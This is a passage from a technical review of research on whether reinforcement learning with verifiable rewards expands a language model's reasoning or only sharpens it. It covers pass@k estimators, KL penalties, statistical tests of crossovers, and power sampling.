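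Wu and colleagues argue from the same formula that the optimum can make rare correct outputs less likely. This contradicts the calculation above, which shows that the optimum can't be the reason a trained model loses correct solutions. They also argue that the optimum always reduces *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, but it can increase entropy. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and each of ten correct answers 1% of the time. Its entropy is 0.8 bits. Removing the wrong answer leaves ten equally likely answers, which raises the entropy to 3.3 bits.

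### Measuring reach with pass@k

*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$, but $p$ is unknown. Making $k$ attempts and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average, because pass@k flattens as $p$ rises, so overestimating $p$ raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

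Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the estimator that most researchers now use. It takes $n\ge k$ attempts at each problem, counts the successes $c$, and computes

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain only failures. With one success in ten attempts and $k=5$, half of the selections include the success, so the estimate is 50%. The simpler formula would give $1-0.9^5\approx41\%$. The benchmark score is the average of the estimates for each problem. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for $k$ up to 100.

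The result also depends on the sampling *temperature*. A higher temperature makes token choices more varied. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a 679-million-parameter model was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Varied attempts are more useful when only one of them has to succeed. Comparing two models at a single temperature may therefore favour one for reasons unrelated to what it can solve.

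Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k for large $k$. For example, on a benchmark with two problems, the starting model might solve each 5% of the time, while the trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| Attempts (k) | Starting model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 8 | 34% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 50% |

The curves cross at 14 attempts. Yue and colleagues found crossings like this on many benchmarks.

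On any one problem, a higher success rate means a higher pass@k for every $k$. So the trained model's pass@k curve can fall below the starting model's only if its success rate fell on at least one problem. The ideal optimum never lowers a success rate, so a genuine crossing shows that training did not reach that optimum.

A crossing doesn't prove that the trained model can no longer find the lost solution. If it still solved the second problem 0.1% of the time, its pass@128 would be 56%, and its pass@10,000 would be almost 100%. With unlimited attempts, every softmax model solves every solvable problem. Wu and colleagues are right that a trained model can't exceed its starting model in that limit, but only because both reach 100%.

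### When is a solution out of reach?

To make practical reach precise, Wu and colleagues define a model's *empirical support* as the set of correct outputs whose probability is above a small threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\operatorname{supp}_\varepsilon(\pi)=\{\,y: R(y)=1,\ \pi(y)>\varepsilon\,\}$$

This definition of empirical support treats all outputs with the same verified answer as one. If a maths problem has only one right answer, a model's support on it is either that answer or nothing. A model that could produce two proofs of that answer before training and only one afterwards therefore has the same support.

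The threshold depends on how many attempts the researchers can run. A solution with probability $p$ fails to appear in $k$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^k$, which is at most $e^{-pk}$. Setting this bound to 5% gives $p\approx3/k$. If none of 8,192 attempts succeeds, the researchers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.037%, or about one in 2,700.

Ten failed attempts at a bug only rule out a success rate above about 26%. Golubev and colleagues' trained coding agent fixed some bugs within ten attempts that the starting model did not, but the starting model might have fixed each of those bugs once in twenty attempts.

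Chance also matters near the threshold. If the starting and trained models each solve a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, each has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 8,192 attempts. There is a 25% chance that only the trained model solves it, which looks like a gain, and a 25% chance that only the starting model does, which looks like a loss. When few problems are gained or lost, some of these apparent changes may be due to chance alone.

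Wu and colleagues also offer a proof that solutions outside the empirical support stay outside it. Their bound allows a sequence's probability to grow by a factor of up to $e^{2\eta TK}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $T$ the number of tokens and $K$ the number of updates. They call the result negligible because $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, but in an experiment $\varepsilon$ is fixed. With a step size of 0.001, 1,000 tokens and 100 updates, the factor is about $10^{87}$, so the bound rules out nothing. The proof also doesn't account for successes on other tasks, which change the same parameters and can make an unseen solution more likely.

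### Why do trained models lose solutions?

Many recipes leave out the KL penalty. Dymetman points out that without it, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores exactly as well as one that gives a hundred different correct answers. The objective therefore doesn't favor the filtered model over one that repeats a single correct answer. Wu and colleagues write that dropping the penalty leads to the filtered model, but that result holds only in the limit as the penalty approaches zero.

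Gradient ascent on the average reward favours common answers. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 80% of the time, correct answer B 5% and a wrong answer 15%, with a separate softmax score for each. The average REINFORCE update to a score is the answer's probability times its advantage. The average reward is 0.85, so A's score rises by 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, while B's rises by only 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075. The wrong answer's score falls by 0.1275. After one such update with a step size of 1, A has 83%, the wrong answer 12% and B 4.6%. B has become less likely even though it is correct and the calculation has no sampling noise.

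*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces this kind of collapse to maximising expected reward, and argues that a KL penalty only works against it. Sampling noise makes the collapse worse. A correct solution with a probability of 1% appears in only 8% of groups of eight attempts. If noise lowers that probability to 0.1%, the solution appears in fewer than 1% of groups, and training has few chances to raise it again.

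A KL penalty can also fail to preserve diversity if it is small and the model can't represent the ideal distribution exactly. In Dymetman's five-output example, one candidate distribution is correct 93% of the time and keeps the three correct outputs in their original proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. With $\beta=0.1$, the varied candidate scores higher, by 0.886 to 0.858. With $\beta=0.04$, the narrow one scores higher, by 0.931 to 0.912. A smaller penalty lets a small gain in accuracy outweigh a larger loss of diversity.

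Experiments support parts of this account. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), diversity kept declining without a KL penalty, and adding one preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy. How much the penalty hurts performance varies a lot between tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with penalties of up to $\beta=0.3$. On the PantryPlan task, the strongest penalty gave a diversity score of 0.93, close to the starting model's 0.91, and a pass@8 of 83%. On MathIR, the same penalty brought pass@8 down to 21%, while a method that replayed correct solutions from earlier in training reached 82%. At $\beta=0.3$, even the optimal policy only multiplies the starting model's odds of success by 28, which isn't enough if that model rarely succeeds.

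Yue and colleagues tried a much weaker KL penalty, with $\beta=0.001$. Compared with training without a penalty, pass@1 was about the same but pass@128 was much lower. So adding a KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent narrowing, although this test is weak evidence about stronger penalties.

The usual penalty also does little to prevent the loss of rare solutions. It averages over the trained model's outputs, so a solution that the model has stopped producing contributes almost nothing. If a solution's probability falls from 1% to zero, the KL divergence rises by only about 0.01. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes alternatives, including the *forward* KL divergence, which averages over the starting model's outputs. With forward KL, a fall from 1% to one in a million raises the divergence by about 0.08, and the rise grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

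### Sharpening without a reward

Some researchers use "sharpening" for a different operation, which makes probable outputs more probable whether or not they are correct. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, define it with the *power distribution*:

$$p_\alpha(y)=\frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^\alpha},\qquad \alpha>1$$

If one output is twice as probable as another, sharpening with $\alpha=4$ makes it 16 times as probable. With $\alpha=1$ nothing changes, and as $\alpha$ grows, the probability of the most likely output approaches 1.

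Suppose a model's most common output is wrong:

| Output | Starting model | Reweighted by reward, β = 0.1 | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50% | 0.005% | 87% |
| Correct, first method | 30% | 60% | 11% |
| Correct, second method | 20% | 40% | 2% |

Reweighting by reward removes the wrong output and keeps the ratio between the probabilities of the two correct ones at 1.5. The power distribution makes the wrong output dominant and raises that ratio to 5. Using the power distribution helps only if a model's most probable outputs tend to be correct. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a follow-up with the same main title, argue that these outputs are often correct for reasoning tasks.

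The two operations are the same if the reward is the model's own log-probability. Substituting $R(y)=\log p(y)$ into the formula for the KL optimum gives $p(y)\,e^{\log p(y)/\beta}=p(y)^{1+1/\beta}$, which is an unnormalised power distribution with exponent $\alpha=1+1/\beta$. For example, a penalty of $\beta=1/3$ corresponds to $\alpha=4$.

Karan and Du proved that sampling at a low temperature differs from sampling from the power distribution. Low temperature raises the probability of each next token to a power and normalises at every step, whereas the power distribution does this to whole outputs. Suppose token A comes first 40% of the time and always has the same continuation, while token B comes first 60% of the time and has three equally likely continuations. The output starting with A is the most probable, at 40%, and the three starting with B have 20% each. With $\alpha=2$, the power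 distribution starts with A 57% of the time, because $0.4^2=0.16$ is more than $3\times0.2^2=0.12$. Sampling at the equivalent low temperature starts with A only 31% of the time, because $0.4^2=0.16$ is less than $0.6^2=0.36$. Zhou and colleagues note that the two distributions can be almost completely different even for outputs of two tokens.

Sampling from the power distribution therefore requires a special algorithm, but no verifier or training. If this sampling matched RLVR's results, the gains from RLVR might not depend on learning which answers are correct.

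## What happens when the starting model gets thousands of attempts?

With enough attempts, a starting model solves nearly every problem that its RLVR-trained version solves, and usually a few more. Yue and colleagues reported this in April 2025, and larger tests since then have mostly had the same result. But the trained model's disadvantage is often only a few percentage points, and some trained models show none.

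For their maths tests, Yue and colleagues used models that another project, SimpleRL-Zoo, had trained and released. SimpleRL-Zoo took four models straight from pretraining, Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and trained them with GRPO on school and competition maths, rewarding only correct answers. Yue and colleagues gave each starting model and its trained version the same prompts, with 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem, a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 16,384 tokens per attempt.

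The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two models with stronger training, including DAPO's, led by almost 30 points on AIME 2024 with one attempt, but their starting models still overtook them.

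Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in coding and in maths problems with images. They also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. In one block of coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not.

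The researchers checked whether the trained model's solutions were unusual for the starting model by measuring their *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds each successive token predictable. The solutions' perplexities were at the low end of the range for the starting model's own solutions, so they were typical of what it might write. But the test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model. Perplexity also averages over tokens, which can hide a single rare step. In a 1,000-token solution, replacing a token that was certain with one that had a one-in-a-million probability would raise the perplexity by only 1.4%.

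### Longer training and lost coverage

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table shows the results for GRPO.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
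| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The paper's summary of this run is that pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The 26.1% is the score at step 150, so the summary leaves out the first 150 steps, which were the most useful. In those steps, pass@1 on the test problems rose by 15 points and pass@256 fell by less than one. In the next 300 steps, the model improved mostly on the problems it had trained on. On the test problems, pass@1 rose by only 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4.

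They ran the same experiment with PPO, DAPO and three relatives of REINFORCE. For each algorithm, they subtracted the trained model's pass@1 from the starting model's pass@256 to measure how far one attempt by the trained model fell short of 256 attempts by the starting model. On the test problems, the gap was between 41 and 45 points for all six algorithms, so the choice of algorithm made little difference. On MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH benchmark, the gap was only 21 to 23 points.

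These comparisons show little loss of coverage. Three of the six trained models beat the starting model's pass@256 on the test problems, and all six did on MATH-500, always by small margins. This suggests that the narrowing depends more on how long training lasts than on RLVR itself.

Wu and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with DAPO. On 675 olympiad problems, its pass@256 fell from 88.0% before training to 86.7% at step 30, 85.5% at step 150 and 79.7% at step 300. At step 30, the trained model failed on 22 problems that the starting model had solved, and solved 13 that the starting model had not. By step 300, those counts were 61 and 5.

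Larger groups may slow this decline. When Yue and colleagues increased the group size from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved, though the starting model still did better. They could run only 220 steps with the larger groups, so part of the improvement may come from the shorter training.

Wu and colleagues also measured the entropy, or variety, of the models' final answers across 32 attempts at each problem. Training roughly halved the average entropy for ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, and cut it by more than 60% for DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model. But both models' individual token choices became less predictable, so their attempts varied more in wording even as they reached fewer different answers.

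Part of that drop is a side effect of higher accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer half of the time and spreads the rest evenly over ten wrong answers. Its answer entropy is 2.7 bits. If training raises its accuracy to 70%, the entropy falls to 1.9 bits, although the model hasn't lost any correct solution. Counting the problems that a model can no longer solve is a better measure of lost coverage.

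### How many problems do trained models gain and lose?

Wu and colleagues did this count with far more attempts than Yue and colleagues had used. They gave the models 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each maths problem, 1,024 or 2,048 at each question in science, coding, language and general knowledge, and up to 16,384 at some logic puzzles. They focused on ProRL because its training was unusually long and included measures to keep attempts varied, such as DAPO's higher clipping limit and a KL penalty. The developers periodically replaced the penalty's reference model with a newer copy.

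| Trained model | Both models solve | Gained | Lost | Share of starting model's problems kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 94% |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 93% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 98% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 97% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 99% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 99% |
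| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 88% |

For every model, the problems it could no longer solve after training outnumbered the ones it could newly solve. In the models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, newly solvable problems made up at most 4% of those the trained model could solve, both in maths and in other domains. The losses were also small, especially in the 14-billion-parameter models.

Wu and colleagues gave OLMo-2, which has 1 billion parameters, only 256 attempts per problem, so chance accounts for more of its gains and losses. This weakens the case that it is an exception, even though 10% of the problems it solved after training were new. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as OLMo-2's 83 to 104 would occur about one time in seven, and one at least as uneven as Phi-4's 16 to 23 about one time in three. A split like ProRL-v2's 48 to 175 would practically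 never occur.

The ratio of 48 to 175 for ProRL covers only standard benchmarks, not everything the model learned. Wu and colleagues separately report results on Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles on which ProRL had trained. Gains were the exception there too, but ProRL did gain solutions to puzzles about dice and about patterns in a row of cells. It lost solutions to puzzles about family relationships and counting animals' legs.

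### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

The main objection to all these tests is that a correct answer may come from wrong reasoning, especially when a model gets thousands of attempts. On AIME, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picks numbers at random would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts and over 99.9% within 8,192. Wu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter starting model solved all 30 problems of AIME 2025 within 8,192 attempts, but this is weak evidence that the model can reason.

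Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, *CoT-Pass@K*, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are correct. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts reach the right answer, but only one of them with valid reasoning. The pass@50 estimate is 99.9%, while the CoT-Pass@50 estimate is 50%.

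They compared DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model with its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B. Under ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up, as in Yue and colleagues' tests. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. In one case, the starting model assumed that a rhombus was a square but still reached the correct answer, 480. Training made little difference on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, two easier sets, and brought no improvement on Minerva.

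Wen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect better reasoning. If valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does, GRPO will on average reinforce valid reasoning, even though the reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use valid reasoning, which succeeds 90% of the time, while invalid reasoning succeeds 10% of the time. The overall success rate is 26%. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, valid reasoning gets an average advantage of 0.90 − 0.26 = +0.64 and invalid reasoning gets 0.10 − 0.26 = −0.16. This explains how valid reasoning can become more common, as it also would under sharpening, but it doesn't show that the model can reason in ways it couldn't before.

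The AIME results are better evidence of that, but they depend on a language model to check the solutions. There were too many to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model check each one three times. They reported results for solutions that passed at least one check, at least two, and all three, and manually checked some of the hardest cases.

The judge's mistakes could favour either model. Suppose the starting model reaches the right answer to a problem 50 times, always with bad reasoning, and the judge accepts 5% of bad solutions. If its errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that it accepts at least one of the 50, which would make the starting model look better than it is. But the judge was also told to look for missing steps, and the starting model's responses are much shorter, averaging about 1,400 tokens compared with 5,000 for DAPO's in Wu and colleagues'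 measurements. The judge could reject a short but sound solution for leaving out steps, and checking it three times wouldn't remove a consistent bias.

Yue and colleagues' hand checks avoid this issue but cover few problems. On the hardest school maths problems, the starting model had valid reasoning for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the starting model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. The pass@k curves for the remaining 18 looked much the same as before. Among the hardest of those 18, the starting model had valid reasoning for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge, and the trained model for 4. Wen and colleagues tested larger models, and six AIME problems are too few to rule out their result.

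Coding is a better check because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, so Yue and colleagues' coding results suggest that guessing doesn't explain the whole effect. Wu and colleagues' counts also suggest this for ProRL, whose first version gained 16 problems and lost 37 across three coding benchmarks. The counts were much closer for AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which gained 7 and lost 9.

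It is also unclear how much the reasoning improves on other kinds of tasks. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on Reasoning Gym puzzles. On some tasks, including geometry, training led the models to write out intermediate calculations that a reader could check and that affected the answer, but rewarding the answer doesn't guarantee this.

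### Temperature, answer formats and contamination

RLVR usually makes a model's outputs less varied, which may put the trained model at a disadvantage when both models use the same temperature. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature (from 0.6 to 0.9 on AMC 2023, for example) until its outputs had about the same entropy as the starting model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the starting model's, so reduced randomness explains only part of the difference.

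Answer formats have the opposite effect, because they usually put the starting model at a disadvantage. A model that has only been pretrained may solve a problem but write the answer in a form the verifier doesn't recognise, and RLVR quickly corrects this. When Wu and colleagues tested models on Reasoning Gym, they changed the prompts and the grading so that format mattered less. For example, their grader accepted a palindrome with spaces between the letters, and fractions in a different notation. They say these changes explain why their results for ProRL differ from its developers' results. With stricter grading, some of the improvement in format would have looked like new ability.

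The starting model may also benefit from having seen the test problems during pretraining. With hundreds of attempts, it might then recall a solution it couldn't work out. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model had an especially large lead on AIME 2025, which took place after Qwen2.5's training cutoff. That fits the contamination explanation, but the result comes from one benchmark with 30 problems.

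RLVR can also add contamination if its training problems overlap with the test, which would make the trained model look better. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's attempts at problems become more alike in structure as it trains, and uses this to look for problems the model has trained on. It also notes that reliable tools for this have been lacking, and that models often do much worse on newer problems.

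### Are the crossings statistically real?

Pass@k curves can cross by chance. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether the trained model was significantly better than the starting model at some number of attempts and significantly worse at a larger number. The test compares the two models problem by problem. It also accounts for the overlap between neighboring results: pass@50 and pass@51 come from almost the same data, so a lower score over a long range of attempts is weaker evidence than it looks.

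Chen Yang retested the four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used, on 1,000 maths problems with 128 attempts each. In all four cases, the starting model's curve crossed the trained model's, at between 25 and 74 attempts. The result was statistically significant only for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and only barely. After a correction for testing several models, it was not significant for any of them.

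The other crossings could still be real. The estimated losses at 128 attempts were around 2 points for the Qwen models, which is hard to detect with 1,000 problems. In one comparable setup, a test of that size had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss. The retest also doesn't directly contradict the 9-point gap on Minerva, because half of its problems came from MATH-500 and half from another model's training data, and its limit was 8,000 tokens instead of 16,000.

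The result depends heavily on the token limit. A starting model that reasons at length often runs out of tokens before it answers, which counts as a failure, while RLVR tends to teach a model to finish within the limit it trained with. Chen Yang compared DeepScaleR, another 1.5-billion-parameter RLVR model, with its starting model at three limits. With 8,000 tokens, the starting model ran out in 31% of attempts and never caught up within 64 attempts. With 16,000, it overtook DeepScaleR, but the crossing wasn't significant. With 32,000, it ran out in 6% of attempts and the crossing was significant.

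For a cleaner comparison, Chen Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems that weren't in DeepScaleR's training data and gave each model 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens. The table shows the trained model's lead in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts | Significant crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
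| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

These results fit Wu and colleagues' counts, in which ProRL lost far more problems than the 7-billion-parameter models. They also make it unlikely that the token limit alone explains the crossings, at least for the smaller models. But on coding problems, neither DeepScaleR nor ProRL showed a significant crossing with a limit of 8,000 tokens and up to 64 attempts.

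In the same analysis, with a budget of about a million attempts, testing 4,000 problems with 128 attempts per model gave an 88% chance of detecting one of the losses, while testing 1,000 problems with 512 attempts per model gave only a 49% chance. So thousands of attempts at the 30 AIME problems are a poor way to measure a loss of two or three points.

### What happens to the lost problems?

Chen Yang found that training made hard problems easier on average, but the effect varied widely from problem to problem. ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

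Most of the loss came from the 2% to 3% of the starting model's solved problems that the trained model never solved. Over 99% of the trained model's attempts on these problems ended normally with a final answer, so running out of tokens doesn't explain the failures. It kept giving the same wrong answer to each problem, often the starting model's most common wrong answer. Chen Yang also gave the trained model up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution by the starting model and had it continue from there. It still failed on most of these problems.

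Other problems that the starting model had solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts became easier. Where the success rate rose, it typically rose two- to sevenfold. These gains raise the average success rate but add little to pass@k at large k, where each problem the model can no longer solve counts as a full failure.

Chen Yang then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four variants of GRPO and gave each version 4,096 attempts at 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version trained on written solutions with supervised learning stayed ahead at every number of attempts.

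### Learning from another model's solutions

Yue and colleagues had found a similar contrast with *distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models built from it, one trained with RLVR and the other trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model beat the starting model at every number of attempts, and they concluded that distillation can add new ways of reasoning. But the RLVR and distilled models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

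Wu and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same problems, once with supervised training and once with DAPO. They gave each version 256 attempts at 1,547 maths problems. If we add up their results for six benchmarks, the supervised version solved 101 problems that the starting model hadn't and failed 50 that it had solved, while the DAPO version gained 48 and lost 112. With a single attempt, DAPO was better on some benchmarks, including MATH-500, where it scored 85% to the supervised version's 78%.

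Wu and colleagues conclude that the RLVR objective itself causes the narrowing, but their experiment doesn't quite show this, because the supervised version also had more information. It learned from complete written solutions, while DAPO had only the model's own attempts and the correct final answers. If the starting model almost never solves a problem, a written solution can show it how, but RLVR has nothing to reinforce until an attempt succeeds.

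### Newer reasoning models

Many RLVR models now start from a model that has already learned to reason at length, often through distillation. Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 such models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with their starting models on maths and physics problems. The study divides each change in single-attempt accuracy into three parts:

- *Finishing* is the gain from reaching an answer before the tokens run out.
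- *Reliability* is the gain from being right more often after finishing.
- *Reach* is the trained model's score on problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the starting model's score on problems where the reverse happened.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Much of this gain disappeared when the starting model got more tokens. On one set of problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the trained model scored 68% and the starting model 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting model scored 80%. In the 16 cases where the starting model almost always finished within the token limit used in training, the gain on physics averaged about 3 points and came mainly from reliability.

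Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets, even under a generous definition, since eight failures by the starting model only rule out a success rate above about 31%. Shan Yang checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, by sampling more attempts or reading the solutions, and confirmed only five. In one batch of 121, the starting model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts.

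One experiment examined what the trained models did better, using physics problems that the starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts and the trained model solved more often. A language model compared a correct solution from the trained model with a wrong one from the starting model, without knowing which was which, and identified the step that made the difference. It found 26 such steps, all of which also appeared in other attempts by the starting model. For 17 of them, the starting model had also written the step in some of its wrong solutions but failed to carry it through.

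*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by examining the internal activity of models as they did arithmetic. RLVR changed how often the models produced correct outputs but left their internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged.

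## How much of the gain is possible without a correctness reward?

If RLVR only sharpened the starting model, other ways of concentrating its output on likely solutions should work about as well, even without checking answers. On MATH-500, careful sampling from the starting model matched most of the gain from RLVR in one study, and training with random rewards gave almost three quarters of it in another. Both methods did much worse on harder competition problems.

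### Power sampling

Karan and Du sampled from the power distribution with an exponent of 4, which strongly favours whole outputs that were already likely. Low-temperature sampling instead sharpens each token choice separately, without accounting for the tokens that could follow.

Normalising the power distribution would require adding up the probabilities of every possible output. Karan and Du avoided this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only needs to compare two outputs at a time:

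1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The algorithm either keeps the new version or returns to the old one.
4. After ten rewrites, the model adds another block and the process repeats, up to 3,072 tokens.

If $x$ is the current text and $x'$ the rewrite, the algorithm accepts the rewrite with probability

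$$A=\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\,q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\,q(x'\mid x)}\right)$$

where $q(x'\mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ when the current text is $x$. If the rewrites come from the model's ordinary distribution, this simplifies to $\min\big(1,(p(x')/p(x))^{\alpha-1}\big)$. With $\alpha=4$, the algorithm always accepts a rewrite that is more likely than the old text, and accepts one that is half as likely one time in eight. Karan and Du drew the rewrites at a temperature of 1/4. The token probabilities then cancel, and the comparison depends on how confident the model was at each step of the two versions. With enough rewrites, the final text is a sample from the power distribution.

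They compared this with models they trained with GRPO on the MATH training problems. The table gives single-attempt scores in percent. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short programs, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Test and model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
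| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on MATH-500 and beat it on the coding benchmark HumanEval, although GRPO had trained only on maths. Its largest lead was on HumanEval with a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, where power sampling scored 73.2% and GRPO scored 13.4%. But GRPO training had lowered that model's score from 21.3%, so this result is weak evidence of how power sampling compares with RLVR that improves the model.

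Low temperature alone accounted for most of the improvement on MATH-500, 19 of the 25 points with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 13 of the 21 with Qwen2.5-7B. Power sampling generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for responses that averaged 679 tokens. With the same block size, that multiple grows in proportion to response length, so it would be about 85 for a 6,500-token response.

Faster versions followed in 2026. *Scalable Power Sampling* replaces the repeated rewriting with extra trial continuations. It takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary sampling and is up to ten times faster than Karan and Du's method. Power-SMC generates many responses in parallel, weights each one, and occasionally replaces the low-weight ones with copies of the others.

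In theory, all of these methods sample from the power distribution if they run for long enough. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that the methods don't reach that distribution with realistic amounts of compute. In one Power-SMC run with 64 parallel responses, the final responses had only six distinct beginnings.

A much simpler method did nearly as well as Power-SMC. Talwar and colleagues sampled several low-temperature responses and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. On MATH-500, this scored 77.0% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 76.9% for Power-SMC. With the base Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 67.2%, compared with 70.6%, but a variant that periodically copied the most likely partial responses reached 70.0%. The gains therefore seem to come from selecting likely responses, whether or not they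 follow the intended distribution.

### Harder problems

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. GRPO training raised the single-attempt accuracy of their starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling and ordinary sampling both scored 10.0%. On AIME 2025, power sampling scored 13.8% and ordinary sampling 9.6%, but taking the most probable token at every step scored 13.3%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, power sampling did no better than ordinary sampling on AIME 2024 or 2025.

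Even on MATH-500, power sampling added only 2.4 to 3.5 points across three models, while RLVR added about 13. These results differ from Karan and Du's partly because Zhang, Lu and colleagues' baseline already sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so it included some of the benefit that Karan and Du counted as a gain.

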